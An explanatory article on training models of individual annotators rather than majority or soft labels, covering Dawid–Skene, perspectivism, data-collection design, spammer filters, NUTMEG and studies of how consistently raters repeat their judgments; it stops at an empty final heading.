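# Modeling individual annotators instead of majority labels

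## What majority labels leave out

Supervised machine learning trains a model on examples for which people have already supplied the answers. A person might mark a comment as toxic or not toxic, grade a tumour on a tissue slide, or pick the better of two chatbot responses. The model learns to give similar answers for examples that nobody has marked. The people who supply the answers are called raters (annotators in much of the literature), each thing they judge is an item, and each answer is a label. Single raters make mistakes, so dataset builders usually ask several to judge the same item, and must then decide what to do when the labels differ. Most train on the majority label, which is the one most raters gave. A smaller number of researchers keep every label, record who gave it, and train a rater model, which predicts the label a particular rater would give an item.

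### From raters to training data

A team that builds a dataset sends each item to a handful of raters. Their answers form a table with a row for each item and a column for each rater, and most of the cells stay empty because nobody has time to judge everything. The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus is one of four datasets in the competition that Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. It contains 7,036 short exchanges, and 872 raters scored the replies for sarcasm from 1 to 6. A full table would need more than six million labels. The raters gave 31,984, about 37 each, which fills about half of one percent of the cells. The share of filled cells varies a good deal with the size of the rater pool. Among three datasets that Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) examined in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*,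 it ranges from 0.3% for a sentiment dataset with 1,481 raters to 17% for a hate-speech dataset with 18.

The team then aggregates each row into one label, usually by majority vote, which removes the individual raters' columns from the data. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, still describes majority voting as the standard way to resolve disagreement.

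Majority voting can correct individual raters' errors when an item has one correct answer and most raters find it. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. At 40% accuracy each, however, the majority is right only 32% of the time. This reasoning also doesn't apply when two answers are both defensible, because the item then has no single correct answer.

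### The same soft label from different raters

Suppose five raters, A to E, judge fifteen comments for toxicity. They all call the five plain insults toxic and the five harmless comments not toxic. The other five comments are sarcastic, and on each of them exactly two raters answer "toxic" and three answer "not toxic", so the majority label is "not toxic". A soft label keeps more information by recording the share of raters who gave each answer, which for each sarcastic comment is 0.4 for "toxic" and 0.6 for "not toxic". It shows how much the raters disagreed but not which raters disagreed. The table shows two ways to get the same shares.

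| Sarcastic comment | Raters who say "toxic", if the pair is steady | Raters who say "toxic", if the pair changes | Majority label | Soft label for "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B | not toxic | 0.4 |
| 2 | A, B | C, D | not toxic | 0.4 |
| 3 | A, B | A, E | not toxic | 0.4 |
| 4 | A, B | B, C | not toxic | 0.4 |
| 5 | A, B | D, E | not toxic | 0.4 |

With the steady pair, A and B call all five sarcastic comments toxic, and C, D and E call none of them toxic. With the changing pair, every rater calls two of the five toxic. A model receives identical data in both cases, whether it trains on majority labels or soft labels. Only the individual labels distinguish the two cases. A steady pair is unlikely to arise by chance, because five raters form ten possible pairs. If the two dissenters on each comment were chosen at random, the chance that comments 2 to 5 would all repeat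 the pair from comment 1 would be one in 10,000.

The difference matters to anyone who acts on the labels. A forum whose members judge as A and B do would want sarcastic comments of this kind removed, but a model of soft labels could predict only that 40% of people object, not which people. The changing pair does not prove that the annotators were careless, because D might consistently object to sarcasm about religion and E to sarcasm about body weight, and the table would look just as scattered.

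In real datasets, majority labels match some raters better than others. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared each rater's labels with the majority labels for the same items, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When raters marked text that expresses disgust, 27 of 82 scored below 0.3. In the sentiment dataset, more than 450 raters, almost a third, had similarly low agreement. For joy, the majority label matched most raters about equally well. These figures may overstate agreement, since each sentiment item had only about four raters and each rater's own vote counted toward the majority. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that low agreement could also mean a rater misunderstood the task or answered carelessly.

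It is less clear whether the neglected raters belong to particular social groups. In the sentiment data, White raters had an average agreement of 0.42 with the majority label and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant gap. The analysis found no significant difference by gender or political affiliation. These results support a milder claim than that of Munir and colleagues, who call majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination. Agreement varied far more within each racial group (a standard deviation of about 0.26) than between the two averages, so knowing a rater's group would be of little help in predicting how that rater departs from the majority.

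### One truth, a distribution, or each rater's answer

What a model should learn to predict depends on how one interprets disagreement among annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, sorts methods partly by whether they predict a single consensus label, the distribution of answers, or the answers of individual raters or groups of raters. These targets also follow a rough historical order.

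The assumption of one truth per item received its classic mathematical form from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They dealt with patient records, where a fact about the patient exists but nobody can look it up, and several fallible observers have written something down. Their model gives each item a hidden true label and each rater a set of error rates, such as the probability that rater A answers "toxic" when the truth is "not toxic". Once the truth is fixed, the raters err independently of one another. The probability of all the labels on one item is then

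P(labels) = Σ over possible truths t of [ P(t) × Π over raters j of P(label from j | t) ].

Neither the truths nor the error rates are known at the start, so the calculation alternates between them. It begins with a provisional truth for each item, for instance the majority label, and counts how often each rater departs from it. Those counts give error rates, which in turn give a new estimate of each truth with more weight on the reliable raters, and the two steps repeat until the numbers stop moving. (This is the expectation–maximisation, or EM, algorithm.)

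Majority voting labels ten of the fifteen comments "not toxic", the five harmless ones and the five sarcastic ones. With the steady pair, A and B have called half of these ten toxic, so each receives a false-alarm rate of 0.5, while C, D and E receive 0. With the changing pair, everyone receives 0.2. In both cases the calculation converges on these rates, and the sarcastic comments remain "not toxic". Dawid and Skene's model therefore uses the raters' identities, but it uses them to give A and B less weight. It also cannot represent that A and B differ from the others only on sarcasm, because its error rates depend on nothing about an item except the hidden truth. Later versions, which Xu and Jurgens trace, add the item's difficulty or topic but still assume a hidden truth. That assumption is sensible for a blood group or a diagnosis, but it would need to be defended for toxicity.

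Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued directly against the assumption. They asked crowds of raters which medical relation a sentence expressed between two marked terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, given to patients with kidney failure, to a tissue disease. Some raters chose "side effect" and others "cause", and both readings looked reasonable. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement carries information about the sentence, and that using ever more detailed guidelines to remove it raises agreement without raising quality. They proposed recording each rater's answer as a row of zeros and ones, with a position for every relation, and adding up the rows. The resulting counts are similar to a soft label. In their experiments, the distribution took at least 15 raters per sentence to stabilize, three or four times as many as the sarcasm corpus has.

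A distribution can also show disagreement that an average hides. For one item in the LeWiDi-2025 competition, four raters scored how far "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are paraphrases, on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average of 1.25 suggests that the questions are weak paraphrases, a view none of the four raters held.

Adding up the rows removes the raters' identities again, though Aroyo and Welty did use the individual answers for quality control. They measured how well each rater agreed with every other rater, to see whether some consistently thought alike. They counted a rater as low quality if she kept disagreeing with the crowd and didn't generally agree with anyone else either. By this rule A and B would probably be safe, because they agree with each other. If A were the only one of the five to object to sarcasm, she would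 risk being excluded as a bad worker, even if she applied the same standard just as consistently.

The remaining target is each rater's own answer. Leonardelli and colleagues use the same data for separate tasks of predicting the soft label and predicting individual answers. In one sarcasm item, somebody says "hi!" and gets the reply "hi", which four raters scored 1, 3, 1 and 2. For the soft-label task, a system should assign half the probability to 1 and a quarter each to 2 and 3. For the individual task, it receives a rater's ID number and should return 3 for the second rater and 2 for the fourth.

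Individual predictions can be combined into a soft label, but they can't be recovered from the soft label alone. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, combined individual predictions in this way for the competition and report soft labels of competitive quality. The modeller can also choose whose predictions to combine, which is the idea behind jury learning. The drawback of modeling individuals is that the model has only about 37 labels from which to learn what is peculiar to one rater, whereas a soft-label model can learn how people in general respond to sarcasm from all 31,984 labels in the corpus.

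### Weak and strong perspectivism

Perspectivism is the view that differing labels can each be valid and should therefore be kept. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues proposed it as a programme in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) and distinguished a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, a team gathers many opinions on each item and then reduces them to a single label by voting, by giving more weight to the more reliable raters, or by letting the raters talk until they agree. In the strong form, the team keeps all the labels when it trains or tests the model. The paper does not apply this distinction consistently. It describes copying each training item once for every label it received as the easiest way to be a strong perspectivist, but its table of methods lists the same technique as weak. Usage has since narrowed, and in the LeWiDi-2025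 competition only the prediction of individual raters' labels counts as perspectivist, with soft labels as the alternative.

Testing has lagged behind training. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites Barbara Plank's earlier finding that most perspectivist papers still score their models against aggregated labels. A model that correctly predicted A's "toxic" label on a sarcastic comment would be marked wrong if the majority disagreed with A.

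Basile and colleagues extend their proposal beyond matters of taste to medicine, where one study of ovarian tumour slides found a kappa of only 0.25. Medicine fits their proposal less well than toxicity does, because low agreement among pathologists strongly justifies collecting more opinions on each slide but does little to show that every opinion is valid.

### A standard, a mistake or chance

When A calls a sarcastic comment toxic and the majority does not, she may be consistently applying her own standard. She may have made a mistake, such as taking the sarcasm literally or misreading the instructions. Or she may have pressed the wrong key or been in a bad mood, and would answer differently on another day. Her label in the table is the same in each case. Fleisig and colleagues cite a finding by Kapania and colleagues that machine learning practitioners could not tell minority opinions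 from noise. Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error among their open problems, along with the question of when the two can be separated at all.

More labels from the same person help to a degree. If A objects to five sarcastic comments out of five, chance is an unlikely explanation, but a misread instruction could produce the same five labels. B's agreement doesn't rule that out, since two people can misread an instruction in the same way. Agreement with the majority is ambiguous too. Munir and colleagues describe paid raters who, for fear of losing their pay, suppress their own view and guess what the customer wants, so a real difference in standards never appears in the labels.

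Comparing raters is also difficult because each one labels few of the items. If the items in the sarcasm corpus had been assigned at random, two raters would share only about 0.15 items on average, too few to compare them directly. A rater model has to use the items' content instead, connecting A's objection to one sarcastic comment with her objection to another. But with a few dozen labels per person, a flexible model can just as easily fit her mistakes. Even if it predicts A's labels better than the majority label does, that doesn't show whether it has learned a stable personal standard or mostly fitted noise. If it has mostly fitted noise, a system meant to act on A's judgment could repeat her mistakes instead of following her standards.

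## Deciding whether to keep individual labels, and collecting them

A team can remove some of this ambiguity before collecting labels by deciding whether raters should apply a given rule or give their own view. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. They argue that most dataset builders have not chosen between the two, so their labels neither follow one rule nor clearly record raters' opinions.

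### Applying a rule or giving one's own view

Suppose a forum's written policy bans insults but allows sarcasm. A rater who is asked to apply the policy and labels a sarcastic comment toxic has made an error, even if the comment sincerely offends her. If many raters make the same error, the policy is probably unclear and the forum can rewrite it. If raters are instead asked for their own views, there is no policy to check her label against. The label may reflect her personal standard, or it may still be a slip. Agreement between raters then reflects how much their opinions differ more than how well they worked.

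Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions affect agreement between annotators. They split 60 UK crowdworkers into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. The own-view group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The rule-based group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question as the rule-based group, but with only a one-sentence definition. Pairs of raters gave the same label 73.9% of the time in the own-view group, 93.7% with the detailed guidelines and 72.5% with the short definition.

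The control group is the most informative of the three. Its annotators disagreed about as often as people who gave their own view, and on much the same posts, so they had probably fallen back on their own opinions. Annotators for many hate-speech datasets got instructions about as long as the control group's, so those labels probably contain a good deal of personal opinion too, whatever the builders intended. The percentages are not typical, because Röttger and colleagues picked only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one.

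A labeling rule can produce high agreement and still be a bad rule. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) describe a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by violence. The researchers focused so heavily on agreement that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll would treat disagreement differently depending on the subject matter. A word count has one right answer, so disagreement about it is noise, but raters draw on their own experience to judge whether a text is sexist, so their disagreement is worth keeping. This is a reasonable default, but the purpose of the labels can override it. Judgments of hate speech are highly subjective, yet a company that enforces a policy on it still needs one answer per post.

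Many tasks mix the two kinds of instruction. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which people could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". They recommend stating such limits before labeling starts.

A team that enforces one policy should still record who gave each label, because that helps it find raters who misapply the policy. It has no reason to predict the raters' private opinions. A team that only needs to know how divided people are can use soft labels, provided enough raters label each item. Modeling individual raters is worth the effort when a decision depends on who objects.

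### Where disagreement comes from

Xu and Jurgens group the sources of disagreement under the item, the task and the rater, and distinguish systematic from random variation. A rater model can learn only systematic variation, and only if the data contain whatever that variation depends on. The table shows whether the main sources in their survey meet these conditions.

| Source | Example | What a rater model can learn |
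|---|---|---|
| Item: ambiguous wording | A comment could be sincere or sarcastic | How a person usually reads such comments |
| Item: missing context | A reply appears without the post it answers | Little, because raters have to guess |
| Task: instructions, scale or interface | Some raters see a six-point scale and others a yes/no question | The effect of each version, if the team records who saw which |
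| Task: order and fatigue | Answers drift late in a long session | The drift, if the team records each item's position |
| Rater: personality, values, experience | One person objects to most insults, another to few | Leniency and stable pattern |
| Rater: group membership | Insiders read slang differently from outsiders | A shared tendency, where one exists |
| Rater: slips and changes of mind | A wrong key, a bad mood | Nothing that carries over to new items |
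| Rater: effort-saving habits | Someone answers "not toxic" every time | The habit, which a model cannot tell from a standard |

Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that agreeable and conscientious people tend to rate more leniently, and that moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. The effects of gender and race vary by task. Xu and Jurgens also find that few existing models represent the task at all, which can cause errors in a rater model. If half the raters worked from an early draft of the guidelines and nobody recorded it, the model will treat the resulting differences in labels as differences between the raters themselves.

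*Who and What?* (2026) supports keeping raters' individual identities as well as their group memberships. It reports that label variation may come less from raters' characteristics or from particular items alone than from how individuals respond to certain items. For example, neither A's age nor the average difficulty of sarcastic comments would reveal that she objects to sarcasm.

### What to record

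Prabhakaran and colleagues describe two ways teams release data in more detail than majority or soft labels. Teams can release each rater's labels under an anonymous code, or release those labels together with the rater's background. A rater model needs at least the anonymous codes, and each person must keep the same code across sessions.

Crowdsourcing platforms often let people label as much as they like, so a few prolific raters can dominate a dataset. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend a cap on labels per person. Each person also needs to label a minimum number of items, because a rater model can't learn much about someone who labels only five. Giving everyone the same quota meets both requirements. Each quota should include some items that everybody labels, so that the team can compare raters directly.

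Hidden repeats, where a rater sees an earlier item again without notice, measure repeat agreement. They have to come late enough that she doesn't remember her answer. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language-technology papers that report repeat agreement and found only 56, most of which repeated the items within the same session. In the two papers that compared different intervals, consistency fell as the interval grew. Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks in their own experiment, and only 16 of the 30 people who began finished both rounds. Those who come back may also be more careful than those who don't.

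Abercrombie and colleagues also proposed a way to interpret repeated labels. If raters agree with themselves but not with one another, they probably hold different standards. If they agree neither with themselves nor with one another, the item is probably ambiguous or the labeling poor. Their test did not support this interpretation. Two researchers sorted the items into straightforward, subjective and ambiguous, but agreed poorly with each other (Cohen's kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task), and their categories were not significantly related to the measured agreement. The test was small, and expert labels this inconsistent make it hard to confirm any theory. For now, repeated labels can show that a judgment is stable but not why it is.

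Background questions should suit the task. Fleisig and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's social media use and their views on whether toxic content was a problem greatly helped to predict their hate-speech labels. Raters for the sarcasm corpus were asked how sarcastic they were themselves. Raters also need to know what their labels are for. In a study Fleisig and colleagues cite, people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than that it had the features the code banned. An "unsure" option keeps some guesses out of the data.

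This makes the data more personal. One Indonesian hate-speech dataset in Xu and Jurgens's list records religion, disability and presidential vote. Combined with a few hundred opinions, these details could identify an unnamed rater. Röttger and colleagues warned their raters about offensive content, let them withdraw at any point and paid at least £16 an hour. Abercrombie and colleagues also paid people who left early. A rater model needs broader consent than an ordinary labeling job because it predicts answers the person never gave. The team should ask permission for that use, store the file linking codes to accounts separately, and delete that file once the repeat labels are collected.

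### What 12,000 labels can buy

Suppose a team can afford 12,000 labels and uses 10% of them for repeats. It could ask 600 people for 20 labels each or 60 people for 200 each. Either way, 10,800 first-time labels remain, enough for five on each of 2,160 items. The figures in the table are based on random assignment, a repeat agreement of 75% (close to the average that Abercrombie and colleagues measured), and a pool where one comment in ten is sarcastic.

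| | 600 people, 20 labels each | 60 people, 200 labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Different items per person | 18 | 180 |
| Sarcastic comments per person | about 2 | 18 |
| Items that two people share, on average | 0.15 | 15 |
| Repeats per person | 2 | 20 |
| Standard error of one person's repeat agreement | 31 points | 10 points |
| Standard error of the average repeat agreement | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
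| Raters from a group that makes up 10% of the pool | 60 | 6 |

The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in an estimate, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p measured on n repeats. With p = 0.75, it is about 10 percentage points for one person with 20 repeats and about 1.3 points for all 1,200 repeats together. The second figure is calculated as if the repeats were independent, but repeats from the same person or of the same item tend to resemble one another, which is called clustering. If all 60 people repeated the same 20 comments, for instance, the average would describe those comments well but would be a less reliable guide to sarcasm or insults in general.

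The design with 600 people is large enough to estimate average consistency and compare groups, since a group making up 10% of the sample has 60 members. It reveals very little about any individual. A person with two repeats can only have a consistency of 0, 50 or 100%, and two sarcastic comments are too few to show that A objects to sarcasm. A model could pool her with raters who answer similarly, but its estimate for her would then depend mostly on other people's labels.

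With 60 people, the team has A's answers to 18 sarcastic comments and can compare her with B on about 15 shared items. If she calls roughly 40% of comments toxic, it can estimate her leniency to within about 4 percentage points. It learns little about small groups, because six people are too few to represent a tenth of the population. The team would have to test separately whether the extra labels per person also improve a model's predictions.

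Even 20 repeats per person are too few to rank people by consistency. An observed rate of 75% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. In Abercrombie and colleagues' study, 16 raters each repeated 200 judgments, and their consistency rates had a standard deviation of only 4.3 points. Sampling error alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 3 points. Measuring one person's rate to within 2.5 points would take 300 repeats, which is more than that person's whole quota of labels. Twenty repeats can help to spot someone who clicks at random on a yes/no question, because that person will give the same answer only about half the time.

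Drop-out weakens both designs. If people leave at the rate Abercrombie and colleagues saw, a team that wants 60 complete records must recruit about 113.

### Removing careless raters and keeping dissenters

Some raters don't read the items. Teams usually filter them out partly by their disagreement with others, which is risky when the team wants to study disagreement. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) describes a typical procedure, for ratings of computer-generated images of people wearing clothes. Each person's 50 tasks included five with obvious answers. The team removed anyone who failed these, gave the same response on more than 80% of tasks, or disagreed with the majority on more than 60%. This cut the labels from 1,149,144 to 480,412. The team then dropped questionnaires on which raters agreed poorly, and average agreement (on Krippendorff's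 alpha, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.286 to 0.550. Deleting people and questionnaires for disagreement automatically produces part of that rise, so the rise can't show that the remaining labels are better.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, measured how well such filters work on two datasets whose builders had already identified the spammers. In one, from a study of chatbot safety, 123 people, including 19 spammers, judged the same 350 items. The other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers with 40 spammers. The filters ranked people by their average kappa with other raters, by CrowdTruth (a set of scores based on Aroyo and Welty's work), or by MACE. MACE, which is related to Dawid and Skene's model, estimates each person's competence, the probability that she gives an item's one true label rather than answering by habit.

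The filters did best when they removed only the lowest-ranked 2 to 4% of raters. In the survey, none of them classified people more accurately than removing nobody, which is right about the 81% who were genuine. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average labels away from those of the genuine raters. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of opinion most.

The filters fail because they are built on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most spammers in these datasets had label patterns much like everyone else's, so label patterns alone are not enough to identify them. The ones who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. A rater who always picks the most common answer agrees with the majority more often than an attentive dissenter does. The evidence is thin, since only two of the 22 datasets that Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues considered were usable, and the spammers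 had been identified by earlier judgments that could be wrong. A 5% limit on removals would also leave most spammers in the data, as they made up 15% of raters in one dataset and 19% in the other.

Test items with answers that nobody could reasonably dispute work better in principle. In the forum example, these could be the five plain insults and five harmless comments. Annotator A would pass, and someone who answered "not toxic" to everything would fail. Time spent per item and a short qualification round add evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinions. Repeat agreement needs more caution than its supporters suggest, because someone who gives every item the same answer agrees with herself perfectly. Whatever rule a team uses, it should mark suspect labels rather than delete them, so that others can check what the filter excluded.

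### NUTMEG and the need for known groups

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses a statistical model to try to separate carelessness from real disagreement. The model keeps MACE's measure of rater competence but replaces the single true label for each item with one for each group of raters. The team using the model must supply the groups, such as age brackets.

The model describes how each label could have arisen. Every group has a true label for every item, and all possible labels are equally likely at the start. When rater j judges an item, she gives her group's true label with probability θⱼ, her competence. Otherwise she ignores it and draws an answer from her own habits, where ξⱼ(a) is the probability that she picks answer a. If her group's true label is t, the two routes together give

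P(rater j answers a) = θⱼ × [1 if a = t, otherwise 0] + (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ(a).

A rater with a competence of 0.8 who otherwise picks "toxic" half the time will call a comment toxic with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 if her group considers it toxic, and with probability 0.1 if not. The fitting procedure searches for the group truths, competences and habits that make the observed labels most probable. If nobody from a group judged an item, the method can estimate the group's label from other items on which the remaining groups have the same estimated labels as on this one.

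Suppose A and B belong to one known group and C, D and E to another. NUTMEG can then label sarcasm as toxic for A and B's group and not for the other, while treating all five as competent. Dawid and Skene's model could only give A and B high error rates. But if the team had grouped the raters by age, and A were in the same bracket as C and D, those two would outvote her and NUTMEG would treat her objections as noise.

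Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the true answers. They created 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels and five ratings each. They varied how often the groups truly disagreed, and raised the average rate of careless answers from 0 to 25%. As disagreement grew, majority voting, MACE and three other methods recovered the minority's true labels less and less often. NUTMEG recovered most of them throughout, and the increase in carelessness lowered its accuracy for the minority by about 4% on average. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. It overestimated disagreement between the groups when there was almost none and underestimated it when there was a lot.

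Small groups need many more ratings per item. In simulations where the groups disagreed on 20% of items, five ratings per item gave 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of the raters. A group that made up 10% needed more than 15 ratings per item to do as well. With five randomly chosen raters per item, about 59% of items would have no ratings from the smaller group. Copying the majority's true labels would already give 80% accuracy, so the 92% is less impressive than it looks.

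These simulations follow the model's own assumptions that each group has exactly one true label per item and that careless raters answer at random, which real spammers mostly don't. Ivey and colleagues also used real ratings to train classifiers to predict how groups defined by gender, age, race or education would rate texts, and tested them against labels from new raters. Cleaning the training labels with NUTMEG improved the predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. In the offensiveness examples, they found that some raters objected to vulgar words even in an encouraging message, while others excused an unkind message as sarcasm. They concluded that the demographic groups probably didn't differ systematically in how they rated offensiveness.

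A rater model is meant to learn such differences between individuals, but NUTMEG treats every departure from the group's label as noise. Ivey and colleagues suggest that a team without background data could form groups from the raters' labels, but they did not test this. A team with 600 people and 20 labels each may only have enough data to model each group's view. A team with 200 labels per person would lose individual patterns if it replaced those labels with group labels before training.

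## How consistently people repeat their own judgments

When someone judges the same items more than once, the part of her judgments that stays the same is her personal standard, and the part that changes is occasion noise. A team that pays for 200 labels per person assumes that personal standards account for a good share of them. The few studies that have measured repeat agreement found anything from near-perfect consistency to very little, depending largely on what people were judging.

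### Four language tasks, two weeks apart

Abercrombie and colleagues retested 16 US crowdworkers after two weeks on four tasks with 50 items each. Xu and Jurgens cite this study for a rate of about 25% inconsistent answers. The crowdworkers judged whether a text was offensive; whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective; whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither (entailment); and whether an expression referred to anything (anaphora). For example, "it" in "it is raining" doesn't refer to anything.

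| Task | Options | Same answer as one's own earlier one | Same answer as another rater | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 |
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 |
| All four | | 74.2% | 66.7% | 7.5 |

These rates are probably lower than a team would see on ordinary data, because Abercrombie and colleagues picked items on which earlier raters had disagreed. The rates match those in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, in which people repeated 74.5% of their hate-speech labels over a similar interval.

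The two tasks with the highest repeat agreement are the only ones with two options, which makes people more likely to repeat an answer by chance. If every option were equally likely, chance would produce 50% agreement with two options and 33% with three. After adjusting for chance on that rough assumption, offensive language is the least repeatable of the four tasks. Its agreement is 49% of the way from chance to perfect, compared with 54% for sentiment, 59% for entailment and 61% for anaphora.

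The difference column matters more for rater models. A rater's new answer matched her own earlier answer only 7.5 points more often than it matched another rater's. If the 16 raters had consistent standards that differed from one another, the gap would have been much wider, especially on items chosen for disagreement. The gap is widest for entailment, which many researchers regard as objective, and is only 6 points for offensive language, where personal standards are the usual reason for keeping individual labels.

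Consistency varied more between items than between people. The least consistent person repeated 67.5% of her answers and the most consistent 81.5%. After subtracting the spread expected by chance, the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points between items and 3 between people. A team would therefore gain more from finding the items that most people answer inconsistently than from replacing its inconsistent raters.

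People can be far more consistent when a rule determines the answer. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents, in which the same phrases recur. When a phrase came up again weeks or months later, the expert chose the same parts of speech 99.3% of the time and always linked each word to the same other word. The paper treats these figures as an upper bound, since repeated phrases are the easiest to annotate consistently. The expert was also correcting a parser's output, so the parser may have increased consistency by repeating its suggestions.

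Even experts don't always repeat their own judgments consistently. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts tagged errors in descriptions of video clips and later tagged 90 of the descriptions again. In Italian, Cohen's kappa between the two passes was 0.66 for English phrasing in the text, but 0.26 for wrongly described actions and 0.19 for missing names. Tagging a missing name takes judgment because the expert has to decide whether the description needed one. Each category has only a few dozen tags, so the exact values are uncertain.

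### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels are not based on any standard. They discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers collect people's judgments of chatbot replies, train a reward model to predict those judgments, and use the model's scores to train the chatbot. They draw on two ideas from research on opinion surveys and decision-making.

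A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. One rater scored a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, and she may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. A model of a rater could learn from constructed preferences which considerations sway her, but it can't learn anything about her values from non-attitudes.

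Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scoring in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people used a similar scale to score how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Neither dataset was designed to retest people, so the researchers searched for pairs of similar requests that the same person had handled. They used a model to turn each request into a list of numbers, and kept pairs whose lists had a cosine similarity (1 for the closest match) of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

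### What the similar pairs measure

Neither percentage is a good measure of repeat agreement. In PRISM, the similarity threshold applied to the requests but not to the replies people scored. Of the 136 conflicting pairs, 135 had identical requests, but only 65 of those had identical replies. In the other 70, people gave different scores to different replies, which they might do even if their standards never changed.

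For a closer analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 65 pairs to 44 in which the same chatbot had written both replies. These are exact repeats, but the researchers selected them because the scores conflicted, so the 44 pairs alone can't show how often people contradict themselves. The rate of contradiction would be about 7% if all 547 pairs without a conflict were also exact repeats, and much higher if few of them were.

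Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs, almost three times the pooled rate of 19.9%. The two figures probably describe different sets of pairs. The appendix lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the 0.9 threshold instead of 683, and 54.9% of them conflict, which is close to the median rater's rate. A few prolific and unusually consistent raters could also produce such a gap, but that explanation is less simple.

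The larger pool is no better as a retest. Its conflict rate hardly changes with the similarity of the requests, going from 54.0% at a similarity threshold of 0.6 to 54.8% for the closest matches. That would be expected if most pairs contained different replies, which people have good reason to score differently. The 56.4% figure is therefore weak evidence that the typical rater contradicts herself more than half the time.

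The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of requests, each scored by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of the pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, they judged one request more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. Going by the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" are cases where someone scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

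The three equivalent pairs are a better test. People's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. These large gaps occurred in 5% of cases for the pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, 22.2% for the pair of questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 24.2% for the pair of requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

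One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, but the raters may have seen real differences between them. On average, they scored one reactor request 15 points higher than the other. One of the software questions includes an assurance that nobody will exploit the weaknesses, and the researcher counted a similar assurance in a different pair as making a request less harmful. The 16.7% probably combines reactions to wording, reasonable distinctions between requests, and occasion noise.

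Ghafouri and colleagues themselves sorted the 44 conflicting repeats into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four signs of confusion or careless reading, and one real but unsettled view. In one non-attitude, a person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified all 18 conflicts over greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes, and they take this as support for their categories. But they partly defined a non-attitude by whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference, so this result is close to circular. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce the same scores. The person who gave the greeting a 10 could have been comparing it with better replies she had just read.

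### Removing inconsistent raters

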